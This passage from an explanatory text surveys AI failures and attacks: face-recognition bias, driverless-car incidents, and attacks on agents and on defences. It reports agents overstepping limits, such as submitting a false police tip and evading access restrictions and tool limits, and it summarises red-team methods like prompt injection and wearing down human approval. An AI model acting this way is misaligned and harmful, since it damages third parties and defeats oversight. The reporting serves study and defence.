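For the templates (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity s is 24/25 = 0.96. Real templates usually contain hundreds of numbers. In a search, the system compares a new photograph with every template in a database and returns those whose score reaches a threshold T.

Raising T lowers the false positive identification rate, since fewer people outside the database get a match. But it raises the false negative identification rate, the share of searches for people in the database that fail to return them. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* explains that a score is not the probability that two faces match, and that developers use different scales, so a threshold of 0.8 can be strict in one product and lax in another.

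Larger databases produce more false matches. If each comparison has a chance q of going wrong, a search of N faces has a false positive rate of

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

If the chance of a false match in a single comparison, q, is one in a million, the chance of at least one false match in a search is 0.1% with a list of 1,000 faces and 63% with a list of a million. An earlier British test of NEC software fits this pattern. Computer Weekly reports a false match rate of one in 60,000 with a list of 1,000 faces and one in 6,000 with a list of 10,000. Some products don't search by making separate comparisons, so testers have to measure their rates directly.

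### The NIST tests

Developers send finished software to NIST, the US standards institute, which tests it on photographs the developers never see. NIST's first report on differences between demographic groups, in December 2019, found that false positive rates often varied by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates often varied by a factor of less than 3. A second report, in July 2022, covered ways to summarise these differences. One measure divides the highest group's rate by the geometric mean of all the rates. For four groups with rates of 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and 0.8%, it gives 2.8, although the highest rate is eight times the lowest.

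The current search test uses 727,975 border photographs as the database and 858,098 visa-style photographs as searches. NIST divides people by sex and by four regions of birth, which stand in for ethnicity. In one example, an algorithm's false positive rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for East European women. In another, the rate for West African women was 19 times as high. In the most even example, no group's rate was more than three times the rate for East European women.

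The make-up of the database explains part of these gaps. It contains 3.4 times as many East Asian women as East European women, so a search for an East Asian woman has more chances to find a lookalike. If false matches occur only within a group, the 200-fold gap shrinks to about 60-fold per comparison. West African women are the smallest group, so their 19-fold gap grows to about 50-fold. The threefold gap could come entirely from the database.

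NIST's *FRTE Demographics* covers a separate test that compares photographs in pairs. Both people in a pair have the same sex, age group and region of birth, and the threshold allows three false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), citing the Federation of American Scientists, reports that the top-performing system of March 2025 had a false positive rate 358 times as high for West African women over 65, the highest group, as for East European men aged 35 to 50, the lowest. That figure apparently compares the extremes among 50 groups, so it overstates the typical gap. But the gaps have narrowed unevenly among the best algorithms, and a high overall ranking doesn't guarantee similar error rates for everyone.

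### The Police National Database

UK police compare pictures from security cameras, phones and social media with about 19 million custody photographs on the Police National Database. They make around 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which the Home Office published that December, reports a test of the software behind these searches, Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID 5.5. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, this version dates from 2020 and Cognitec has since released several updates.

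The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers, mostly from agencies for actors and extras. It searched for them among about 180,000 real custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. In 3,513 searches, the database also contained another picture of the volunteer, and the software ranked it first in all but three of these. In the other 3,914 searches, the volunteer was not in the database, so any match was false.

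The table converts the results into expected numbers per 1,000 searches. The second column covers searches for people who are in the database. The others count searches for people who are not in the database that return at least one false match.

| Threshold | Correctly found | False: all | False: white | False: Asian | False: Black | False: Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 919 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
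| 0.85 | 974 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| 0.80 | 990 | 27 | 0.4 | 40 | 55 | 99 |
| 0.75 | 995 | 131 | 24 | 186 | 237 | 385 |
| 0.70 | 998 | 326 | 116 | 437 | 510 | 716 |

Suppose police search for 1,000 people, 400 of whom are in the database. At a threshold of 0.80, the software finds 396 of them and returns false matches for about 16 of the other 600 people. At 0.70, it finds 399 and returns false matches for about 196. Lowering the threshold therefore adds three correct matches, but also about 180 searches with false ones.

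The average for Black subjects combines very different rates for women and men. At 0.80, the false positive rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. The evidence that a gap exists is strong, but its exact size is uncertain, because only 60 of the volunteers were Black women and the 0.04% rate for white subjects probably comes from a single false match.

A threshold of 0.90 removed all the false positives, but the software then failed to find 17% of Black men, 9.5% of white men and 1% of Asian men.

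The real database is about 100 times larger than the test database and has a different demographic mix. In the figures that the laboratory used, white men accounted for 69% of arrests and Black women for 1%. If the custody photographs have a similar mix, a search for a white man covers about 70 times as many faces from his own group as a search for a Black woman covers from hers. This could narrow or even reverse the gap in false positive rates, although each comparison between two Black women would still be more likely to produce a false match.

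For people in the database, the risk of a false match also depends on whom the police search for. When the National Physical Laboratory searched for every group equally often, Black women made up 37% of the top false matches at a threshold of 0.70. When it reweighted the results to match each group's share of arrests, they made up 9%, which is still nine times their share of arrests.

### The dispute over the threshold

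Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but withdrew the order a month later after forces complained. The higher threshold had also reduced the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%.

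In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.85 lost only 2.4% of the correct matches. The police lost many more results, for two likely reasons. Many of the lost results may have been false matches, which the higher threshold was meant to remove. But pictures from security cameras are often worse than the volunteers' photographs and may get lower scores, so the change may also have removed many correct matches. To distinguish these explanations, the police would have to record how many possible matches turn out to be right, which the published figures don't show.

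The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold they now use, but the Home Office says the operational setting finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

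### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought a replacement from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a test with the same volunteers and photographs. False matches scored at most 3,051 on Idemia's scale and correct matches scored at least 3,981, so any threshold between these values gave no errors for any group.

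Idemia's gaps return at other settings but are much smaller than Cognitec's. When 2.0% of all Idemia searches gave a false match, the rate was 2.4% for Black subjects and 1.5% for white subjects. When Cognitec's overall rate was 2.7%, its rates were 5.5% for Black subjects and 0.04% for white subjects. At a very strict threshold, Idemia's software found 95% of people overall, including 90.2% of Black women and 96.0% of white men.

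The software could still make errors in service despite the perfect result. Even if all 3,914 searches were independent, zero false matches would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.08%, and searches for the same volunteers are not fully independent. The test also used good photographs and a database about a hundredth the size of the real one. The threshold might have to change for poor photographs, and the gaps could then reappear.

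The Home Office planned operational tests for early 2026. In November 2026, the police inspectorate still found bias in the algorithm, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. According to CaraComp, the inspectorate counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% of them returned at least one possible match. That share doesn't suggest that police now use a strict threshold, though it may not be comparable with the earlier 56%.

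### From a false match to an arrest

Police guidance treats a match as a lead, not as evidence. A trained operator compares the faces, and an investigator then looks for other evidence. The laboratory did not test how many false matches these checks catch. Human checks are also weaker than they may seem, because the software picks the most similar face among millions, so even a wrong match can look like the person sought. Agreement from an officer or witness therefore adds less than an independent identification would.

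The inspectorate found that some investigators didn't know they needed further evidence before acting. Bot Mutiny reports that in a small number of cases, officers relied on matches so heavily that they took inappropriate action. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database, but Wilding and Boffey note that nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a false match. Poor records would also make wrongful arrests harder to trace to a search.

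Such arrests have happened in the United States. In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for theft after a face recognition search wrongly matched a shop's security footage to his driving-licence photograph, and held him for about 30 hours.

Live recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a list of wanted people, raises fewer false alarms. In London in 2024–25, 2,067 of 2,077 alerts were correct, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. The ten errors amounted to 0.5% of alerts but only 0.0003% of faces scanned, so a police force can quote a much lower error rate by counting every face scanned. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist, says that London police detained him for 30 minutes after a false alert, and he is suing them. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex Police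 paused its live system over possible accuracy and bias risks.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, considers police face recognition too dangerous even if it is fully accurate (Guariglia, 2025, *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*). But the UK government has chosen to regulate it, and the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announces new laws and an independent watchdog.

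### Why the error rates differ

False negatives depend strongly on image quality. NIST lists examples such as too little light on dark skin, too much on fair skin, and a camera not adjusted for a very tall or short person. Better photography can reduce some gaps without changing the software. Poor pictures are also a problem for police. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2* reports that Scottish reviewers found a "sizeable portion" of images from 2019 to 2024 unusable for face recognition.

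False positives also occur with excellent photographs, mainly because two people look alike. A network's measure of similarity depends partly on its training. A network trained on few faces from a group may not learn the details that distinguish them, so their templates are close together and more pairs score above the threshold. The 2019 report offers some support for this explanation. Several algorithms from China, whose developers presumably had many East Asian faces to train on, had low false positive rates for East Asian people, unlike most other algorithms.

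Training data may not explain everything, since some faces are harder to tell apart. The laboratory's volunteers included a pair of identical twins, and both products scored the twins' photographs as high against each other as they normally score two photographs of one person. But Idemia's results on the same volunteers show that most of Cognitec's gap was avoidable.

### What uneven errors offer an attacker

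A system normally applies one threshold to everyone because it can't adjust to the person in the picture. Operators often choose that threshold to meet a target for the overall false positive rate. But people trying to get past a face-recognition gate can choose who makes the attempt, so their chance of getting through isn't the overall rate.

If a building used Cognitec's software to control its entrance gate, with a threshold of 0.85 and a database like the one in the test, the chance of admitting at least one intruder would grow with the number who tried, just as false matches grow with the size of a database. At the overall rate of 0.2%, a gang of 20 people would have a 4% chance of getting someone in. If the gang recruited only Black women, for whom the rate is 1.2%, the chance would rise to 21%. The gang could work this out from the published table, without any technical skill. The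 same error that exposes innocent Black women to suspicion in a police search would make the gate less secure for everyone who relies on it.

Someone who wants to avoid recognition can exploit false negatives in the same way, for example by approaching a camera where the light is poor for their skin tone.

An operator can reduce the first risk by setting the threshold for the group with the highest false positive rate. To keep every group's rate below 1%, this building would need a threshold above 0.85. Raising the threshold from 0.85 to 0.90 would increase the share of people wrongly turned away from under 3% to about 8%. Training for the worst-performing group, as with the bird classifiers, might reduce these wrongful rejections. Buying a product whose error rates differ less between groups might also help, provided the operator checks its results for each group at the threshold they intend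 to use.

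## Records of failures and attacks in service

Laboratory tests measure how often a system errs under conditions the tester chose. Records from service describe failures in actual use, but only those that someone noticed and wrote down. Some of the fullest records concern the driverless taxis of Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo owns all its cars, monitors them on the road and must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Such a report starts a recall, which for a software fault usually means only a software update.

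A driving system can fail in perception, prediction or planning. Perception identifies what is on the road, prediction estimates what it will do next, and planning chooses an action, often by deciding which of several rules takes priority. Waymo left the space for the cause of the defect blank in its reports to NHTSA on school buses, floods and roadworks, but its descriptions of the defects mostly show which of the three failed.

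### School buses

US drivers must wait while a stopped school bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes cars that stopped or were stopping for a bus and then drove on too early.

The fault came from two features that had not caused this problem separately. An older rule keeps the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way, and the older rule made it drive on. The car had detected the bus and yielded, so perception had worked. The prediction was wrong, and the planning rules then put clearing the way for the bus ahead of waiting for it. A test of the new predictions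 without the older rule could easily miss this fault.

The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring recorded a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then proceeded while the stop arm was still out. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. Between 5 and 17 November, they updated all 3,067 cars so that avoiding an obstruction no longer took priority over waiting. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions resulting from the fault.

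The regulator, NHTSA, learned of the problem from the news. Its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on 22 September in which a car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its far side, close to children getting off.

The update did not end the violations. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), covers a case in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent a remote worker in Michigan a question asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other drivers also passed the bus during the same stop.

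### Flooded roads and closed freeways

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that it might be unable to cross, slowed down and drove on. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), cars on faster roads could respond to such water by slowing without stopping. Again, the system detected the hazard but responded to it wrongly.

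Waymo did not yet change that choice, but the same day it used weather-related restrictions and altered maps to keep its cars away from fast roads at times and places where flooding was more likely. It then recalled 3,791 cars. In its reply, NHTSA recorded that Waymo had not yet supplied a final remedy and asked for an amended report. Limiting where a system operates is a reasonable defence against distribution shift if the operator can predict where the shift will occur, which weather forecasts make easier for floods than for most other shifts.

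NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) begins with six perception failures in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, in which Waymo cars failed to recognise signs closing a freeway ramp and drove into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes that improved the cars' awareness of closures.

A month later, on 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered roadworks another way, by driving between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo says the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given more weight to avoiding another hazard on the freeway, or both. Under the second explanation, a car could detect the cones correctly and still drive between them.

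Waymo again stopped freeway driving and recalled 3,871 cars. The June update improved recognition of roadworks, raised their priority over other hazards, and made a car slow down when it detected it might already be in a construction zone. The last change is useful because it doesn't require the first two to work perfectly. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June.

In the autumn, the cars entered closed lanes again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) counts eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or injury. On 10 November, a car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. *Waymo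 issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports the two recalls that followed. One covered cars entering closed lanes, and Waymo was still working on a permanent fix at the end of November. The other covered cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, a fault that a software update had already addressed.

The recurrence shows that the June update had not solved the whole problem. Nobody can say whether it made entries rarer without knowing how many closures the cars passed correctly. KataGo had similar trouble with rings of stones, where each repair covered the known cases but missed variations, although the roadworks failures recurred without an opponent looking for the gaps.

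### The label that kept changing

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators at the US National Transportation Safety Board found from the software's records that the car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was over 100 metres away.

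| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
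| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted where an object would go by combining its past positions with a goal typical of its label. A vehicle in a lane, for example, would probably follow the lane. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the past positions, so it treated Herzberg as a new object with no history of movement each time, although she had been crossing the road steadily. The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, but only if it kept classifying the object as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

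The failure came mostly from the system changing its label for the woman and from a design that erased the evidence at each change. A test that scored each label separately would have missed this, since "bicycle" was a defensible label for a woman pushing one.

The planning rules then cost more time. When avoiding a crash required harder braking than the system normally allowed, the software held back for one second to check that the danger was real, because Uber was worried about false alarms. From 43 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, stopping at the maximum permitted deceleration of 7 m/s² takes at least

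v² / 2a = 19.3² / 14 ≈ 27 metres

The car was about 50 metres away when the software first applied the label "bicycle", 2.6 seconds before the impact, and about 22 metres away when it recognised the danger, 1.2 seconds before the impact. The design also ruled out full braking just to make a collision less severe if the software calculated that it could not avoid one. The design left that braking to the safety driver, who was watching a television show on her phone.

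Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as the limit allows even when a crash is unavoidable. The company told investigators that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). That figure comes from Uber's own analysis of a crash it already knew about, so it is stronger evidence that the changes address this crash than that they would prevent future ones.

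### Fewer crashes and repeated recalls

Waymo's crash record is very different from its recall record. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) contrasts the company's safety figures with California's ban. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes over more than 270 million driverless miles than comparable human drivers would have had. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the difference as 841 crashes. These figures imply that Waymo had about 185 injury crashes, or 0.7 per million miles, and that human drivers would have had about 1,026, or 3.8 per million miles.

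An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, supports the direction of the claim. It examined about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The advantage varied a lot between cities. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports an advantage of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, and Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) reports that Austin is an exception to the average. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, cautions that crash data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. Choosing different roads and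 drivers for the comparison would change the percentages, but only a very large error would erase a gap of this size.

The recalls are consistent with these figures. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault or from the closed lanes in autumn, so neither adds to the crash count. Even a fault that did cause crashes could be hidden by the average. Suppose cars drive one mile in 10,000 through roadworks, and a fault gives them 400 injury crashes per million miles there, more than 100 times the human average. This adds 0.04 to the overall rate of 0.7 per million miles, and the 82% advantage shrinks to about 81%. A roadworker's risk depends on the rate in roadworks, and the crashes that Waymo avoids elsewhere do little to reduce it. Average accuracy can hide the same problem in classifiers, and worst-group accuracy exposes it.

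Driverless cars also repeat each other's mistakes, because every car in a fleet runs much the same software. When one person misreads a row of cones, the next driver may well read it correctly, but seven Waymo cars made the same error on one day. Shared software also lets a company correct errors quickly. Waymo installed the school-bus fix in its whole fleet in less than two weeks, faster than anyone could retrain 3,067 human drivers.

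### What incident records miss

Two honest counts of the same problem can differ because they cover different incidents. Waymo traced 12 citations to its school-bus fault, while Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025). The Texas count covers only that state but includes violations from any cause. NHTSA opened its investigation with a single reported incident, but thought it highly likely that others had occurred, given how far the cars drive.

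The AI Incident Database (2026), a public collection of reports about harm from AI, puts all 13 roadworks events of April and May into one record, which its editors created two days after Waymo filed the recall. The number of records therefore depends partly on editors' decisions and companies' disclosures, so a rise may not mean that AI failures are becoming more common. Errors can also enter when figures are repeated. Rivers gives 4,488 cars for each November recall, whereas The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a report of 3,871, the number in the June filing.

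Most records also omit the number of times the system could have failed. In October 2025, Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, or about 14 million miles over the seven weeks of the citations, which makes one citation per 1.2 million miles. But a car can pass a school bus illegally only when it meets one that has stopped. If that happened once every 10,000 miles, the cars met about 1,400 stopped buses and received a citation in roughly one of every 120 encounters. The true number of encounters would measure the fault far better than the mileage does.

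Whether anyone records a failure depends on who is monitoring the system. The bus in Austin carried cameras that photograph vehicles passing its stop arms, so a violation there was more likely to be recorded than one beside a bus without cameras. Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode before the death in Tempe. Most were minor, but in one a car had driven into a post in a bicycle lane, and in another the safety driver had to take over to avoid a head-on collision. Those two might have prompted questions if anyone outside the company had known of them, but IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Arizona's authorities had collected no safety information from the companies testing there.

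### Unintended actions on real websites

Software agents leave less visible traces than cars. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. On a Philadelphia police page, it filled in a form to say that it might have information about an unsolved murder, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026). *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (CBS News, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later.

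Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts such cases into four kinds:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to evade the limits of the model's own tool for fetching pages.

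Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal impact, and it notified each agency.

No outsider attacked the model in these cases, so they count as unintentional failures. To the website's owner, however, the first and third look like an intruder's work and would require the same protection. The agent often seems to have been competent at its task, but a limit that should have stopped it did not. The cases resemble the cars that drove between the cones to avoid another hazard in that respect, though nobody has shown that the causes are similar.

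Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the incidents it reported earlier from cybersecurity tests, in which models took offensive actions against real systems. One possible explanation for those incidents is that the models mistook the real systems for simulations. To test this, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real. Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, although it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. Anthropic also found that the models kept to their assigned exercises and did not try to hide their actions. It thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to attack.

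These disclosures have the same weakness as the recall filings, since the developer finds, describes and grades its own failures. Anthropic also withheld some details and the names of the organisations involved, partly to avoid exposing flaws in those organisations' systems. Its account is good evidence that the behaviour occurs, but does not include how often.

### How real attackers work

Evidence about attackers comes from the companies they target. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue that real attackers of machine-learning systems mostly use simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore given low priority to the defences in the research literature. One of their cases concerns a commercial detector that examines the appearance of web pages to catch phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. Attackers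 evaded it with simple changes, such as blurring or cropping the logo, that don't require computing the gradient, or slope, of the detector's loss.

Simple tricks are more economical when an attacker can try many times. Suppose a crude change costs $1 and works 5% of the time, while a computed one costs $500 and works 90% of the time. Each success then costs $20 on average with the crude method and about $556 with the computed one. But if the attacker has only one try at a prize worth $10,000, the crude method gains $499 on average and the computed one $8,500. A spammer should therefore be more likely to use crude changes than someone attacking a single well-guarded system.

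*Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Siva Kumar and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with people at 28 organisations, 25 of which lacked the right tools to secure their learned systems. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 271 practitioners and concluded that the attacks researchers study are all possible in practice, but that researchers often assume attackers have more information than they usually would. Surveys like these record what staff have noticed or fear, so an organisation that cannot detect attacks on its model will have few to report.

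### A year of attacks on agents

More direct evidence comes from red teams, groups that attack a system with its owner's permission. Microsoft's first list of agent failures, published in 2025, was largely a forecast. It drew on the company's own red team, reviews by other groups in the company and interviews with outside developers of agents. The revision of June 2026 followed 12 months of attacks on deployed agents, which confirmed some of the predictions and contradicted others. The table lists the seven failure modes that Microsoft added.

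| Failure mode | What happens |
|---|---|
| Supply-chain compromise | An outside add-on contains plain-language instructions that change the agent's behaviour |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent to another end |
| Trust escalation between agents | A compromised agent claims a false identity or extra permissions, and the coordinating agent doesn't check |
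| Visual attack | An agent that operates a screen reads instructions that people can't see, such as tiny text |
| Session contamination | Material from early in a session biases the agent's later steps |
| Plugin abuse | A tool's description, or the server behind it, carries instructions that can override trusted tools |
| Disclosure of design | The agent reveals its tools, its instructions or the rules for when it must ask permission |

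The red team most consistently exploited human approval, the step where an agent is supposed to ask a person before it acts. Sometimes the attackers wore people down with requests, and sometimes they took advantage of the agent not always asking. They also split a harmful action into steps that each looked harmless. If a reviewer wrongly approves 5% of harmful requests, an attacker who can trigger 20 of them has a 64% chance of getting at least one through, and a tired reviewer will approve more than 5%. In several cases, the attack needed no human action after someone had started the agent.

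Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, was the most reliable method of attack. A single success could have a lasting effect, because an agent with a memory may store the instruction and follow it in later sessions. Many of the most damaging attacks depended on details of the agent's design, which the red team could often get by asking. An attacker who starts with black-box access can thus gain much of the knowledge of a white-box attack, without the transfer methods that researchers use against image classifiers.

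Microsoft describes how often these attacks worked in phrases such as "very high frequency", without counts, so its findings are more useful for ranking weak points than for estimating risk. A red team also tries the methods it knows, and its results show what works against agents, whereas the 2022 argument is about what criminals choose to do.

The history of OpenClaw is better evidence for that. This open-source framework for building agents appeared in January 2026, and people used it to create more than 2,100 agents within 48 hours. Investigators found 336 malicious plugins in its marketplace, including some that posed as trading bots and stole login details. More than 1,800 installations leaked passwords or access keys in the first week, and an audit found 512 vulnerabilities, one of which let an attacker take control after a single click. The thieves disguised ordinary malicious software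 as something people wanted, much as thieves did before agents existed. This supports Apruzzese and colleagues, as does the way Tumblr's users got past its filter.

Some people run long searches outside the laboratory, as Bill Swearingen did to design his car wrap, although he was a researcher giving a demonstration. A search can also have effects that no record would trace back to it. For example, a Go expert learned a simple method of beating KataGo from a program trained to defeat it. If he had been a criminal, investigators would have seen him use the method but not the search that produced it.

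The records are also biased towards crude attacks, because those are easier to notice. Anyone who inspects a page can see a blurred logo, but a picture with a few brightness steps added to each pixel looks normal, so a company that finds it among its detector's mistakes will probably record it as an ordinary error. The records contain few computed attacks, which is therefore decent evidence that such attacks are uncommon against targets that attackers can try repeatedly, but much weaker evidence about the rare attacker who needs to succeed only once.

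## Tests of defences

A company that knows attackers blur logos to get phishing pages past its detector can train the detector on blurred logos or reject every page with one. Either would stop that trick, but an attacker who notices may crop the logo instead. The company could also stop its staff from sending passwords to unfamiliar addresses, which helps even when a page fools the detector.

Many published defences work like the first two responses. They did well against known attacks but failed against attacks designed specifically to defeat them.

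### Defences that hid the slope

Most attacks on image classifiers follow the slope of the loss, so a defence can appear to work by making the slope useless. For example, a program might round every pixel to the nearest multiple of 16 before the classifier sees it. Pixels of 100 and 101 both become 96, so the slope is zero and a gradient search can't determine which way to change the pixel. But 105 becomes 112, so an attacker who raises a pixel from 100 to 105 still changes the classifier's input by 16, and the weakness remains.

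Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on this effect. Some included steps like rounding, some added randomness, and some used such long chains of calculation that the slope shrank to almost nothing or grew enormous. For steps like rounding, the researchers ran the defence normally but calculated the slope as if the step had left the picture unchanged, which is nearly true. For randomness, they averaged the slope over many runs. They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. Used alone, the six kept between 0% and 9% accuracy under attack, compared with 47% for adversarial training, which did not hide the slope.

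A tester can often spot a hidden gradient from results that make no sense. A one-step attack should not beat a many-step one, an attacker without access to the model should not do better than one with full access, and allowing larger changes to the input should help the attacker. Athalye and colleagues listed five such signs and warned that they might not cover every case. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) reports that other researchers then began to use the list as a sufficient test, which it is not.

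### Testing by someone who knows the defence

The lasting lesson was that researchers should test every defence against an adaptive attack, as Carlini and colleagues insist. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) estimates that the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

They then broke 13 recent defences, even though almost all had undergone adaptive tests. The original testers had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Others had maximised a poor measure of success, so even a perfect search could leave the picture correctly classified. The successful attacks were simpler than the failed ones and used only known tools. For 12 of the 13 defences, the original researchers accepted the result, and the other team did not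 reply.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate an adaptive test, because each defence needs its own attack. This puts defenders at a disadvantage, because they have to show that no attack works, and a single successful one is enough to break the defence.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, reported that 12 language-model defences also failed against adaptive attacks, though most had originally shown near-zero attack success rates. The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, so their result shows that these defences can fail but gives little indication of how much an attack would cost.

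### Why prompt injection is hard to stop

Some of those defences were meant to stop prompt injection. An application built on a language model usually joins the developer's instructions and outside material, such as emails or web pages, into one stream of text. The model has no separate channel for commands, so it can treat a sentence in the outside material as an instruction. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him, and the model may follow it.

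Databases had a similar problem called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers solved it by sending the command and the text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Language models have no such separation, and David C thinks there may never be a complete fix. He warns against products marketed as able to "stop" prompt injection, and against filters that block known phrases, because there are endless ways to reword an instruction.

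### What the detectors learned

A learned detector is supposed to do better than a list of phrases. Some detectors are separate filters that read the text before the main model does. Other defences train the main model itself on harmless and malicious examples. Both learn from collections of past attacks, which tend to share superficial features. The attacks often come late in the prompt, contain certain words and cover few topics.

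*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used only harmless text to test whether defences rely on these cues. It tested two training methods, StruQ and SecAlign, on Llama 3 and Mistral. When a prompt contained two general-knowledge questions, Llama 3 with StruQ refused to answer the first 6% of the time and the second 90% of the time. Without StruQ, the figures were 0.5% and 4%. For Mistral with SecAlign, they were 1.1% and 89.6%.

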